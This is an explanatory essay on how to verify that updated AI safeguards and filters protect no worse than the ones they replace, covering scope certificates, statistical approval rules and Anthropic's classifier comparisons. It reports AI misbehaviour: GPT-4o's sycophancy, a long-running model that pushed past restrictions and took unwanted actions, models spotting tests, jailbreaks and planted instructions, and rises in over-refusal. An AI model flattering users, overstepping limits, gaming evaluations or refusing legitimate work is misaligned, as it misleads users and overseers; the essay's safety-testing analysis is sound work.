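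In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi says that following all of OpenAI's list would put the company far ahead of present practice but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that the list relies on enumerating risks, and a list can't include a danger that nobody has thought of. That objection is serious for a new and more capable model, but it matters less for a replacement filter, because the verifier can compare the new version directly with the old one.

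A bigger problem here is that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and leave out deployment, as The Indian Express notes. By November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced, but the safety reviews it requires come before a model moves to a new stage, and a filter can change while the model stays at the same stage.

### Old arguments that nobody reopens

A safety case can also become false without anybody editing it. The researchers from Oxford and SaferAI give the example of a company that swaps in a new model. Help Net Security explains that the new model behaves differently at once, while the monitor keeps checking it against the old model's behavior until someone updates the rules. The monitor itself has not changed since it passed its tests, but those tests assumed the old model's behavior.

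Two careful teams can each make the other's prediction wrong. In the earlier example of independent layers, the filter misses 4% of harmful requests and the model answers 10% of those, so 0.4% succeed. The filter team proposes a looser filter that misses 9% and, using the model's old figure, predicts that 0.9% will succeed. Meanwhile, the model team proposes a version that answers 25% of the harmful requests it receives and, using the filter's old figure, predicts 1%. The people deciding on each change might accept about 1%, but once both changes are in, 2.25% of harmful requests succeed.

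Similarly, OpenAI stopped relying on sandboxing alone after the Hugging Face break-in. A sandbox that contains one generation of models may not contain the next, even if it is unchanged.

The remedy is mostly record-keeping. Every assumption in a safety case should be recorded with the component and version it depends on. When somebody proposes to change that component, the company can look up each argument that relies on it, and the person responsible for the argument must confirm or reopen it before the change goes in. If two proposals affect the same argument, one person should judge them together.

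*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that keeping such arguments current is hard at scale because evidence arrives constantly, revising arguments automatically is computationally complex, and the field lacks common standards and robust tools for doing so. A company could start by manually updating the few arguments about safeguards that protect users from severe harm. The person responsible for each argument would still need to know what a change altered, and the proposer's description is only a prediction of that.

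### Committing to a scope

One way to find out what a change alters is to run the old and new versions on the same inputs. OpenAI did something like this in July 2026 before it redeployed a model that works on long tasks. It replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, with a new monitoring system in place. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is decent evidence that the repair worked, but the replay included only cases of past misbehaviour, so it couldn't show what else the new system would do differently.

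Usama and Qadir proposed a broader comparison in November 2026. Before training, the developer writes a rule that determines whether any given input is within the declared scope, and publishes the rule's hash. After training, the operator runs the old and new versions on the same traffic and counts the decisions that differ outside the scope. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so the operator can use ordinary, unlabelled requests.

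A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a different string, so when the developer later reveals the rule, anyone can check that its hash matches the one published earlier. Until then the rule stays secret, which is useful if it would tell attackers where a filter is about to loosen. A dishonest proposer could publish ten hashes for ten different scopes and reveal only the convenient one, so the verifier should accept only one hash per proposal.

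The hash should cover the whole proposal, including the tolerance. Usama and Qadir left the tolerance out of their hash, so they had to allow for four possible tolerances, which made the error limit on one of their tests four times stricter.

Let *E* be the declared scope and *x* a request drawn from normal traffic. A decision is "changed" if the two versions decide differently on the same request. Three probabilities describe the result:

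- Scope size: *m* = P(*x* is in *E*)
- Leakage: *λ* = P(the decision changed, given that *x* is outside *E*)
- Containment: *κ* = P(*x* is in *E*, given that the decision changed)

One of the experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on medical questions, with medicine as the declared scope. Medical questions made up 18.4% of the traffic. The update changed 22.1% of decisions inside the scope and 9.9% outside it. For 1,000 requests, that is about 41 changed decisions among the 184 in scope and about 81 among the other 816. Leakage, the share of out-of-scope decisions that changed, is 9.9%. Containment, the share of changed decisions that were in scope, is 41/122, or about a third.

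Leakage means little without the scope size, because a proposer who includes every possible request in the scope has no leakage. It also means little if the proposer can choose the scope after training, because they can then declare exactly the requests whose decisions changed and again report zero.

### How far narrow updates spread

Usama and Qadir assembled 34,136 multiple-choice and classification queries from eleven domains, including medicine, law and news. They used models from three families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The updates resembled common business requests, such as getting better at legal questions or filing science and technology news under "business". The researchers also reran the unchanged models with the queries grouped into different batches, because regrouping causes small numerical differences that can change a close decision. This alone changed 0.4%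 to 1.2% of decisions, depending on the model, so nobody could certify leakage below that level.

The low containment mentioned earlier, 7% to 36% for updates in medicine, law and news filing, came from LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the news update increased the share of science and technology articles filed under business by 83 percentage points, as intended. But about 90% of the decisions it changed were unrelated to classifying news, and accuracy outside the scope fell by 10.5 points.

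"Business" had always been option C in the training questions, so the model had partly learned to prefer the letter C. Shuffling the options preserved the intended change and cut leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%. Nobody reading the proposal would have predicted the preference for C. A biology filter trained to let clinicians through might likewise learn to pass anything written in a clinical tone.

The medical update's effects outside medicine were harder to detect. There, 7.7% of answers switched between right and wrong, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so average accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

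Usama and Qadir tested whether the proposer could have declared a better scope. They first asked an AI judge which queries fell within each update's description, but its scores predicted which decisions outside the scope would change about as well as a coin toss. A pilot run with a quarter of the training predicted them well in seven of eight cases, which is a good reason to let proposers experiment before they file. But widening the scope to cover the predicted changes isn't much of a solution, because the developer would have had to declare 19% to 40% of all traffic to get leakage down to 5%.

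### Training a change to stay in scope

The better solution was to alter the training. Usama and Qadir used a known technique that they call anchoring, which gives the model a second objective:

training loss = task loss + *β* × KL(old ‖ new)

The task loss falls as the model learns the intended change. KL is a standard measure of how far the new version's answer probabilities have moved from the old version's, averaged here over ordinary prompts outside the scope. The number *β* sets how heavily the training penalises that movement.

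The penalty works because it targets the cause of the leakage. Across 256 trained variants, leakage and the KL divergence outside the scope had a rank correlation of 0.94. Training more gently, or mixing in the old model's answers on some ordinary queries, either left too much leakage or lost much of the intended change.

With anchoring, leakage on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 21.8% to 1.6% for the news update and from 9.9% to 3.3% for the medical one. No ordinary LoRA update could be certified as leaking at most 5%. On the two main models, all six anchored updates for medicine, law and news were certified at that level after 200 to 1,750 unlabelled out-of-scope requests. Retrained versions passed again on held-out queries.

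Anchoring reduced Qwen2.5-7B's already small medical gain and mostly failed on Mistral-7B. It also needs prompts in the same format as the traffic it is meant to protect, so a developer can't anchor a filter on general chat and expect its verdicts to stay the same.

Small unintended changes still add up over a series of updates. After four ordinary updates, the two main models decided differently from the originals on 19% and 41% of the traffic outside all the declared scopes, compared with 4.3% and 5.8% after four anchored updates. The total change that the certificates allow grows faster than the measured change, because each certificate allows up to 5%, and 20 together allow 100%. A developer therefore still needs to compare each candidate with a fixed reference version.

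### One certificate at 5%

Suppose the decider wants assurance that leakage is at most 5%, and accepts a 5% chance of certifying an update that leaks more. In the simplest test, the decider chooses the number of out-of-scope requests, *n*, beforehand and passes the update only if none of the decisions on them changes. If the true leakage is 5%, each decision has a 95% chance of staying the same, so the update passes by luck with probability 0.95ⁿ.

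0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 5.1% and 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%

So 59 requests are enough if the verifier checks the results only once. In practice, people watch the results arrive and are tempted to stop when they look good. In a simulation with a 2% limit, Usama and Qadir recalculated an ordinary statistical bound after every five requests and stopped once it met the limit. This wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was right at the limit, instead of the intended 5%.

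Their main test stays valid however often the verifier looks. If no decision has changed, it certifies 5% leakage once

(*n* + 1) × 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which first happens at *n* = 158. If one changed decision turns up along the way, the test needs 210 requests.

Most of the extra requests are needed because this test doesn't require a tolerance fixed in advance and can certify whatever level the evidence supports. A second test in the same paper, which requires the tolerance beforehand, also allows constant checking but needs only 68 requests if nothing changes. So a proposer who commits to a tolerance early can save the verifier more than half the work.

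All three numbers depend on the requests being independent random draws from the traffic the system will receive, and on nobody having used them to train or choose the candidate.

### Certifying a filter

The method failed on open-ended chat. Rerunning an unchanged model in different batches altered the substance of 11% to 21% of its responses, according to an AI judge whose error rate nobody had measured. With that much noise, the method could not certify that any update had leakage of at most 5%, or even 10%.

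A filter is a more promising subject because it outputs a decision to allow or block. Usama and Qadir tested refusals by the models themselves rather than filters. On 720 unsafe prompts, the ordinary medical update changed 1.4% to 2.1% of the decisions to refuse, compared with 0.3% to 1.0% from rerunning the unchanged models. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one kind of update.

A certificate shows where behaviour changed, but not whether it improved. The new biology filter could stay within its declared scope and still make worse decisions there. The lower miss rates in categories 1 to 9 would count as leakage unless the proposer had declared them, because any undeclared change counts, good or bad. Checking whether protection has improved requires a separate test with labelled requests.

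For a safeguard, the choice of traffic matters even more. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a candidate that let every harmful request through and treated the rest as before would change at most 0.1% of decisions, so it could easily qualify for a 5% certificate. Usama and Qadir found a milder case. One anchored update changed only 5.3% of decisions outside its scope on average, but about 90% of those in one group of closely related questions. They recommend declaring and certifying important groups separately.

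The biology filter needs a separate sample of harmful requests for each of the ten categories. Suppose category 10 lies outside the declared scope and its miss rate rises from 4% to 9%. At least 5% of the decisions there have then changed, and a fixed sample of 59 harmful requests from that category would show at least one change about 95% of the time. But the decider's tolerance in the example is one point, and ruling out more than 1% leakage takes 299 requests per category with no changes. If some decisions change, the verifier must count how many harmful requests the new filter lets through that the old one blocked, and how many it blocks that the old one let through.

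## Testing whether protection has improved

The verifier can measure the change in protection for a single category by comparing the number of harmful requests that only the new filter misses with the number that only the old one misses. To call the new filter an improvement overall, the verifier needs evidence both that it is no worse in any category and that it is better in the category the proposer set out to fix, since either can be true without the other.

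Suppose a new filter's miss rate is half a percentage point higher in each of ten categories. With a tolerance of one point per category, the filter counts as no worse, even though it protects people less in every category and fixes nothing. A filter can also fix the problem it targets but fail somewhere else.

The two claims don't necessarily limit over-refusal, so the decider also has to set a limit on it. In practice, changes sometimes increase it. In Anthropic's tests of its coding tool, its model Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Someone who saw only the results for harmful requests would have seen a clear improvement and missed the increase in over-refusal.

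In the invented example, the proposer wants to fix over-refusal. "Better" therefore means that the filter wrongly blocks fewer clinicians, and "no worse" means that it performs no worse on the ten categories of harmful requests. The limit on over-refusal still matters for everyone else, because a filter that lets more clinicians through could start blocking microbiologists.

These results should not all be combined into one score. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes a way to compare deployed AI systems that scores only some failures. It subtracts the cost of failures that can reasonably be priced, such as a refund issued by mistake, from the value a system delivers. For severe harms, it sets a maximum probability and excludes any system that exceeds it, however useful the system is. Safeguards need the same treatment, because otherwise a company could offset a loss in category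 10 with time saved for its customers. A fixed limit is crude, and it will sometimes reject a filter that loses slightly too much protection but would help thousands of patients. The decider can allow for that by setting wider tolerances for less dangerous categories, provided they are set before the results arrive.

### Three rules for approving a candidate

Let *d* be the measured change in the share of harmful requests blocked in one category, new filter minus old, so a loss is negative, and let *ε* be the tolerance. The standard error, *σ*, describes how far *d* typically lands from the true change because the test used a limited number of requests. For an error rate of 5%, the multiplier *z* is 1.645. Zhang, Wu and Qian compare three rules in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*.

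| Rule | Install the candidate if | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | *d* ≥ −*ε* | The measured loss is within the tolerance |
| No detected harm | *d* + *zσ* ≥ −*ε* | The test has not proved that the loss is too large |
| Non-inferiority | *d* − *zσ* ≥ −*ε* | The test has ruled out too large a loss |

The rules differ only in how they treat *zσ*, the allowance for noise. The point-estimate rule leaves it out, the no-detected-harm rule applies it in favor of the candidate, and the non-inferiority rule applies it in favor of the current version.

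A candidate passes the no-detected-harm rule if *d* is at least −*ε* − *zσ*, so more noise (a larger *σ*) makes the rule easier to pass. The non-inferiority rule requires *d* to be at least −*ε* + *zσ*, so more noise makes it harder to pass.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a candidate with a true loss of 20 points, a tolerance of 5 and a standard error of 10. It passes the no-detected-harm rule about 56% of the time and the non-inferiority rule less than 0.1% of the time. With a quarter as many test cases, the standard error doubles and the same candidate passes the no-detected-harm rule about 81% of the time. With four times the original number of cases, it passes about 9% of the time. The no-detected-harm rule therefore gives a proposer who wants a bad filter approved a reason to test it less.

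They also simulated a candidate tested in 32 categories, with 512 cases in each. It was better than the old version in 31 categories, but its average score in the remaining one fell by 0.022, just beyond a tolerance of 0.02. Over 20,000 trials, the no-detected-harm rule released this candidate 99.7% of the time, the point-estimate rule about 41%, and an exact version of the non-inferiority rule 2.6%.

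The loss was barely over the limit, so releasing the candidate would not have been disastrous, and a larger loss would have triggered the alarm more often. But the no-detected-harm rule also got worse as the number of categories grew, starting from 92.7% with only one. Checking 32 categories for harm will produce a few bad results by chance, so the simulated rule required stronger evidence before raising an alarm in any of them. This reduces false alarms about good candidates but makes bad ones harder to stop.

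An experiment at Intel shows the same problem with real models. In *Enmo Safety*, Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026) added safety instructions and simple filters to chat models, then let another model revise these safeguards. With the revised safeguards, GPT-5.3-Codex resisted instructions planted in documents better than it did without any, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 1.3% to 10.7%. Across the 150 test items, the safeguards fixed four failures and caused ten new ones. If the model were equally safe with and without them, a split at least this bad would occur about 9% of the time, so a test for harm at the 5% level would not have flagged the change. Khan and colleagues point out, however, that the rise appeared on every benchmark of harmful requests.

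They accept a revision only if unsafe behaviour does not rise, refusals of harmless requests rise by at most two points, and at least one of the two improves. These conditions are sensible, but they applied them to point estimates from small samples, where a single case can change the outcome. One revision failed at first because a platform error had lost one of its results, so its one unsafe answer in 89 was a higher rate than the previous version's one in 90. The revision passed after they changed the rule to compare only items with results for both versions.

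Ordinary language can obscure which of these rules was applied. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 "performs comparably" to Opus 4.8 on tests that include child safety and user wellbeing. "Comparably" could mean a non-inferiority result or a failure to find a difference, so anyone judging a proposal that uses the word should ask which is meant and what the tolerance was.

### The tenth category

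Suppose the verifier runs both biology filters on the same 100 harmful requests from category 10, with a tolerance of one point.

| | New filter blocks | New filter misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter blocks | 88 | 8 |
| Old filter misses | 3 | 1 |

The old filter misses 4 requests and the new one 9. The new filter gains 3 blocks and loses 8, so *d* is −5 points. For paired yes-or-no results, the standard error is

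*σ* = √[(0.03 + 0.08 − 0.05²) / 100] ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 points

and *zσ* is about 5.4 points.

| Requests | *d* − *zσ* | *d* | *d* + *zσ* | No detected harm | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −10.4 | −5 | +0.4 | Passes | Fails |
| 400, same proportions | −7.7 | −5 | −2.3 | Fails | Fails |

With 100 requests, the company could truthfully announce that it had found no significant loss, although the new filter missed more than twice as many requests as the old one. With 400, the standard error halves, so the same loss becomes detectable. The point-estimate rule rejects the new filter at both sample sizes, but with only 100 requests, a luckier sample could easily have led it to accept the filter.

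Running both filters on the same requests usually makes the comparison more precise, because requests that are easy or hard for both cancel out. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this pairing to check whether making a model cheaper to run has made it worse. In a typical case, where a model gets about half the questions right and the two versions' scores differ on about 10% of them, treating the scores as independent would overstate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. Pairing helps much less in category 10 (3.3 points instead of 3.5), because the two filters mostly miss different requests.

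Kübler and colleagues' test counts only the cases where the two filters disagree and checks whether the new one lost significantly more than half of them. Here it lost 8 of 11. If the filters were equally good, the new one would lose at least that many about 11% of the time, so the test would not flag it. The test was designed to detect damage while rarely raising a false alarm, and it does that well, but it would be a mistake to treat the absence of an alarm as approval.

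They also recommend dropping test questions on which the two versions are unlikely to disagree, since those add work but no evidence of damage. A verifier applying a tolerance can't simply follow this advice, because a one-point tolerance means one in a hundred of all requests in the category. Removing the easy requests would change what the decider agreed to.

### How many requests a verdict takes

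A candidate has to pass the non-inferiority rule in all ten categories, so running ten tests doesn't increase the risk of wrongly approving it. If the filter is unacceptably worse in category 10, for example, it is approved only if the test for that category wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other nine tests can only reject it. Each category can therefore be tested at the full 5% level, and so can improvement and over-refusal, provided the candidate must pass those tests as well.

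A good candidate that must pass in all ten categories has ten chances to fail by bad luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate that was slightly better in every category, with 512 cases in each. It passed 96% of the time with one category, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. With 2,048 cases per category, it almost always passed.

For the nine categories in which the new biology filter is better, we assume that 3% of harmful requests get past only the old filter, 1% get past only the new one, and 1% get past both. The old filter therefore misses 4% and the new one 2%, a true improvement of 2 percentage points. A one-point tolerance would allow the new filter to be 1 point worse than the old one, so it is 3 points better than the limit.

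The company also wants a reasonable chance of success. Suppose a filter this good in all ten categories should pass at least 80% of the time. Sharing the 20% chance of failure equally allows 2% per category, which corresponds to a second multiplier of 2.054. The variance of a single paired result is 0.03 + 0.01 − 0.02², or 0.0396. A normal approximation then gives

*n* ≈ 0.0396 × (1.645 + 2.054)² / 0.03² ≈ 602

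The verifier needs about 600 requests per category, or 5,400 for the nine. Zhang and colleagues also derive a figure from a distribution-free bound, which makes no assumption about how often the two versions disagree:

*n* ≥ (*W*² / 2*γ*²) × (√ln(1/*α*) + √ln(*K*/*β*))²

Here *W*, the range of a single paired result, is 2, since results run from −1 to +1. The distance from the limit, *γ*, is 0.03. The error rate *α* is 0.05, the number of categories *K* is 10, and the accepted chance of rejecting a good filter, *β*, is 0.2. These values give about 30,600 requests per category, or 275,000 for the nine.

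The distribution-free bound is much larger because it must cover filters that disagree about nearly every request, while these two disagree about 4%. But the figure of 600 relies on a guess about that 4%, and the normal approximation is rough when only about six requests get past the new filter but not the old one. A verifier could plan for 600 plus a margin, then judge the results with a test designed for paired yes-or-no data.

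Both figures are valid only if the test requests are independent draws from the kind of requests the filter will face. A thousand rewordings of one jailbreak are not independent, so they provide much less evidence than a thousand separate requests. The figures also depend on the system behaving the same way in a test as in use, which may not hold for a model that recognises tests.

Approving a filter that is only as good as the old one takes more test requests than approving a better one. If each filter alone misses 2% of the requests, the candidate is only one percentage point inside the limit, and the normal approximation gives a required sample of about 5,500 requests per category. This burdens useful maintenance, such as moving a filter to a cheaper model, where nobody expects protection to improve. For biological weapons, experts might have to write most of those requests by hand. Widening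 the tolerance to three points would reduce the number to about 600, but the decider would have to accept in advance that protection in a category might fall by up to three points.

It is easier to show that the new filter blocks fewer legitimate requests. Suppose 0.8% of legitimate requests are blocked only by the old filter and 0.2% only by the new one. A test on about 1,700 legitimate requests then has an 80% chance of showing an improvement, and ordinary traffic contains plenty of such requests. The rule is still *d* − *zσ* > 0, but *d* is now the fall in wrongful blocks.

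In experiments on real data, Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to read handwritten digits, blended old and updated versions, and tested the blends with the distribution-free bound. All ten runs kept the old network. In five of them, the candidates were slightly more accurate than the old network on average, but the researchers had only 35 to 37 test images per digit and a tolerance of three points. With so few images, a candidate needed a measured gain of about 38 points to pass, which is impossible when the old network already reads about 95% of digits correctly.

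Keeping the old version was the right response to weak evidence. But if no candidate can ever pass a company's approval rule, staff will soon start working around it. Before testing, the verifier should calculate whether a good candidate could pass, and tell the decider if it couldn't.

### Trying many candidates

The 5% error rate applies to one candidate, tested once. If a team submits 100 bad candidates and installs any that passes, one will probably pass by chance. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with 100 candidates that were all slightly beyond the tolerance. Testing each at the 5% level let a harmful one through in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the candidates, so that each had to pass at the 0.05% level, cut this to 3.0%.

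Dividing the error rate among the candidates means each test needs more requests. With 20 candidates, each gets 0.25%, and the biology example needs about 1,040 requests per category instead of about 600. The team can usually save effort by comparing candidates on its own data and sending the verifier only the favourite. If the team wants the verifier to test several, it can rank them beforehand. The verifier then tests them in that order at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure, and the company may install any candidate that passed. If the first one fails, the company keeps the old filter, so the team should start with the candidate most likely to pass.

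The same problem arises when the team resubmits a rejected candidate. If the team repairs category 10 and the verifier reuses the old requests, the repair may work on those requests and few others. The verifier should therefore use new requests for every attempt. It can tell the team which category failed, but should not reveal the individual requests while it plans to reuse them on other candidates.

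Regular retraining also raises the risk of a wrong approval. A company that retrains its filter every two weeks runs 26 tests a year. If every candidate were exactly at the limit, and each test had a 5% chance of wrongly approving it, the chance of at least one wrong approval would be 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74%. Most candidates won't be that bad, so the real figure should be lower. Still, the decider could set one error allowance for the whole year and divide it among the tests. Comparing each candidate with a fixed reference version would also limit the accumulated loss.

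### When another model marks the test

A filter's decision is easy to record, but testing the whole system also requires determining whether the final answer gave real help. Human experts are expensive, so developers often use another AI model to grade the answers. The grader's mistakes add noise and can also make a loss of protection look smaller than it is.

Suppose the grader flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones. If the true failure rate is *r*, the measured failure rate averages 0.05 + 0.85*r*. A true rise of 1.1 percentage points then appears as a rise of about 0.94 points, which is within a one-point tolerance no matter how many requests the verifier uses. If the grader's error rates are the same for both versions, the verifier can correct for this by lowering the tolerance to 0.85 points.

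*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar correction for testing whether a single system's failure rate is below a limit. The verifier assumes the system is unsafe until the data show otherwise. People label a small set of answers, and the verifier uses those labels to estimate the grader's two error rates. The verifier then adjusts the pass mark to allow for the grader's errors and for the uncertainty in estimating them.

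With the grader above and a limit of 5%, a system exactly at the limit would have 9.25% of its answers flagged. Suppose people label 100 harmful and 500 harmless answers to check the grader, which then marks 10,000 answers. The formula from Feng and colleagues then requires a flagged rate below about 7.6%. Almost 90% of the variance behind that safety margin comes from having only 500 harmless examples, so a few hundred more human labels would help, but another 10,000 AI-marked answers would make little difference. Feng and colleagues also show that if the grader is poor enough, it is better to ignore its marks and use only the human labels.

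The correction fails if the grader's mistakes favour one version. In the Intel experiment, an AI judge marked some summaries as successful attacks because they mentioned an instruction planted in the document, even though the model had only described it. Khan and colleagues found that this error accounted for most of the apparent successes against GPT-5.3-Codex under two of the setups. Someone should therefore read a sample of the cases where the old and new versions received different grades before accepting the totals.

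### Anthropic's two generations of classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a good real example because the company has published figures for harm, over-refusal and cost. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first generation reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to under 5%, tested on kinds of attempts left out of its training. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations.

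This evidence would pass. Adding a filter to an unchanged model can only block more, so protection couldn't fall in any category, and a fall of more than 80 points in successful jailbreaks is far too large to be luck. Over-refusals rose by 19 in 5,000 conversations (0.38%), and a normal approximation puts the upper end of the range at about 0.52%. The classifiers would therefore meet a limit of one extra refusal in 100 but narrowly miss one in 200. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so a separate limit for chemists might have changed the result.

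The thousands of hours people spent attacking the classifiers can't replace this test, because the target was an earlier prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The prototype's robustness doesn't establish that the later version, which has a low refusal rate, is also robust.

The successor replaced the earlier classifiers, so protection could fall and the full set of tests applies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares it with a rebuilt version of the first generation. A "high-risk vulnerability" in this comparison is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

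| | First generation, rebuilt | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk vulnerabilities found | 13 in about 695,000 queries | 1 in about 198,000 queries |
| Refusals in ordinary traffic | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Computing cost, first generation = 100 | 100 | 3.5 |

The cost saving is beyond dispute. The over-refusal rate also looks fine, though the size of the improvement depends on the comparison. Anthropic announced an 87% drop in refusals from the 0.38% rate in the first paper. The drop is about 32% when compared with the rebuilt first generation. An intermediate version had a refusal rate of only 0.036%, so a company already using it would have seen refusals rise slightly. All these rates are so low that the successor would pass any reasonable limit.

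The evidence on harm is weaker than it looks. People found 14 high-risk vulnerabilities in the two systems together, and about 22% of the queries went to the successor. If the two were equally robust, the successor would account for one or none of the 14 about 15% of the time. The figures suggest an improvement, but it isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. At that level, they do rule out a vulnerability rate more than about 1.5 times the old one. Whether that is good enough depends on how large an increase the person deciding will tolerate, and they might well refuse to risk a 50% higher rate in a safeguard against biological weapons.

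Even this calculation treats the queries as independent and the two tests as alike, and neither is quite true. One determined attacker can send thousands of related queries. Between the tests, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward, and gave attackers sample questions with marking guides. The guides and larger reward should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, which strengthens the evidence for the successor, but the new questions may have been harder for attackers. The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

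In a separate experiment on saved attacks, the researchers combined two detectors and chose the weights that gave the best result on the test set. Equal weights did nearly as well, so tuning on the test set probably inflated the result only slightly, and human attackers later provided new evidence. But the published comparison pools chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions, so it can't show that the successor is no worse in each area.

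Under these rules, the successor would pass the tests for cost and over-refusal but fail the one for harm, because the evidence doesn't show that it is no worse in every category. That doesn't make it a bad classifier, and keeping the old one has its own risk, since attackers found four ways to get it to answer all eight questions. Anthropic could settle the matter by putting the same model behind both systems, having people attack each with the same questions and rewards, and running every attack against both. Replaying old attacks would be quicker but would make the successor look better than it is, because people designed many of them to beat its predecessor.

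While that test runs, the company could use both classifiers and block any request that either one flags. Protection could not fall, and the successor would add only 3.5% to the computing the old classifier uses. Refusals would total at most about 0.12% of traffic, if the two never flagged the same request. Anthropic would wait a few weeks longer for its savings, but it would also have a record of every request on which the classifiers disagreed.

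## What tests before release miss, and how to catch it afterwards

A sound statistical result describes one version of a system on one set of requests. It can still mislead the decider if the test set leaves out cases that matter, if attackers adapt to the new safeguard, if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or if the company installs something other than what the verifier tested. Adding more test requests of the same kind would not fix these problems, so some checking must happen after approval.

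### Cases that nobody tested

Tests mostly cover failures their writers have seen before. In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff a new model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying, and it took unwanted actions that the pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and restored limited access after strengthening the model and its safeguards. Improving the model's results on the new tests also made it behave more safely in use, so tests drawn from real incidents seem worthwhile.

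Attackers devise new attacks after release. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* that, to their knowledge, attackers can get round every current detection system under some conditions. A new filter's miss rate before release is based on attackers who have never encountered it, while the old filter's rate reflects months of attempts to beat it, so the comparison is biased in favour of the new filter. The decider should schedule further tests of the new filter on fresh attacks, perhaps one month and three months after release.

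OpenAI found the long-running model's faults while only a few people could use it. Earlier, in April 2025, a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed reached everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to please people at the expense of honesty. The new model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

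OpenAI's standard tests generally showed good results, and the small number of users who were given the model seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly mentioned sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style.

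The user trial was a poor way to find this fault. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the training had just rewarded the model for getting good ones, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial.

OpenAI then had to weigh good metrics against the unease of a few experts, and it launched the update. In its account, OpenAI wrote "we decided" without naming a person or committee. The testers had little formal power to stop the launch. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while the tests for deception and hallucination were mainly used to track progress.

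The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night, staff edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, which was itself an emergency change. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the reversal, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

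OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and changed its approval rules. It said problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a launch, even if the evidence was indirect or qualitative and user trials looked good. It promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be small, but it promised to announce subtle updates in future, along with their known limitations.

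The new power to block a launch is the most useful of these changes, but it is unclear how much concern should be enough to use it. An expert's feeling that something is off is weak evidence, and if every such feeling stopped a launch, many good updates would never be released. A reasonable rule would let a written objection delay the launch until the verifier has built a test for that concern. Testing GPT-4o for flattery for a few days would probably have done OpenAI less harm than reversing the update did.

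### Models that recognise a test

Even a test that covers the right behaviour can give a misleading result if the model recognises that it is being tested, which AI researchers call evaluation awareness. *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Infobae, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that each generation of models is better at spotting artificial data or obstacles that look planted. A test that seemed realistic to one generation may therefore look fake to the next. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese models going from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

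In November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared results from a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the reverse of the obvious fear, which is that models behave well only when they think someone is checking.

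The models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Their guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that the test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and that six models are a small sample.

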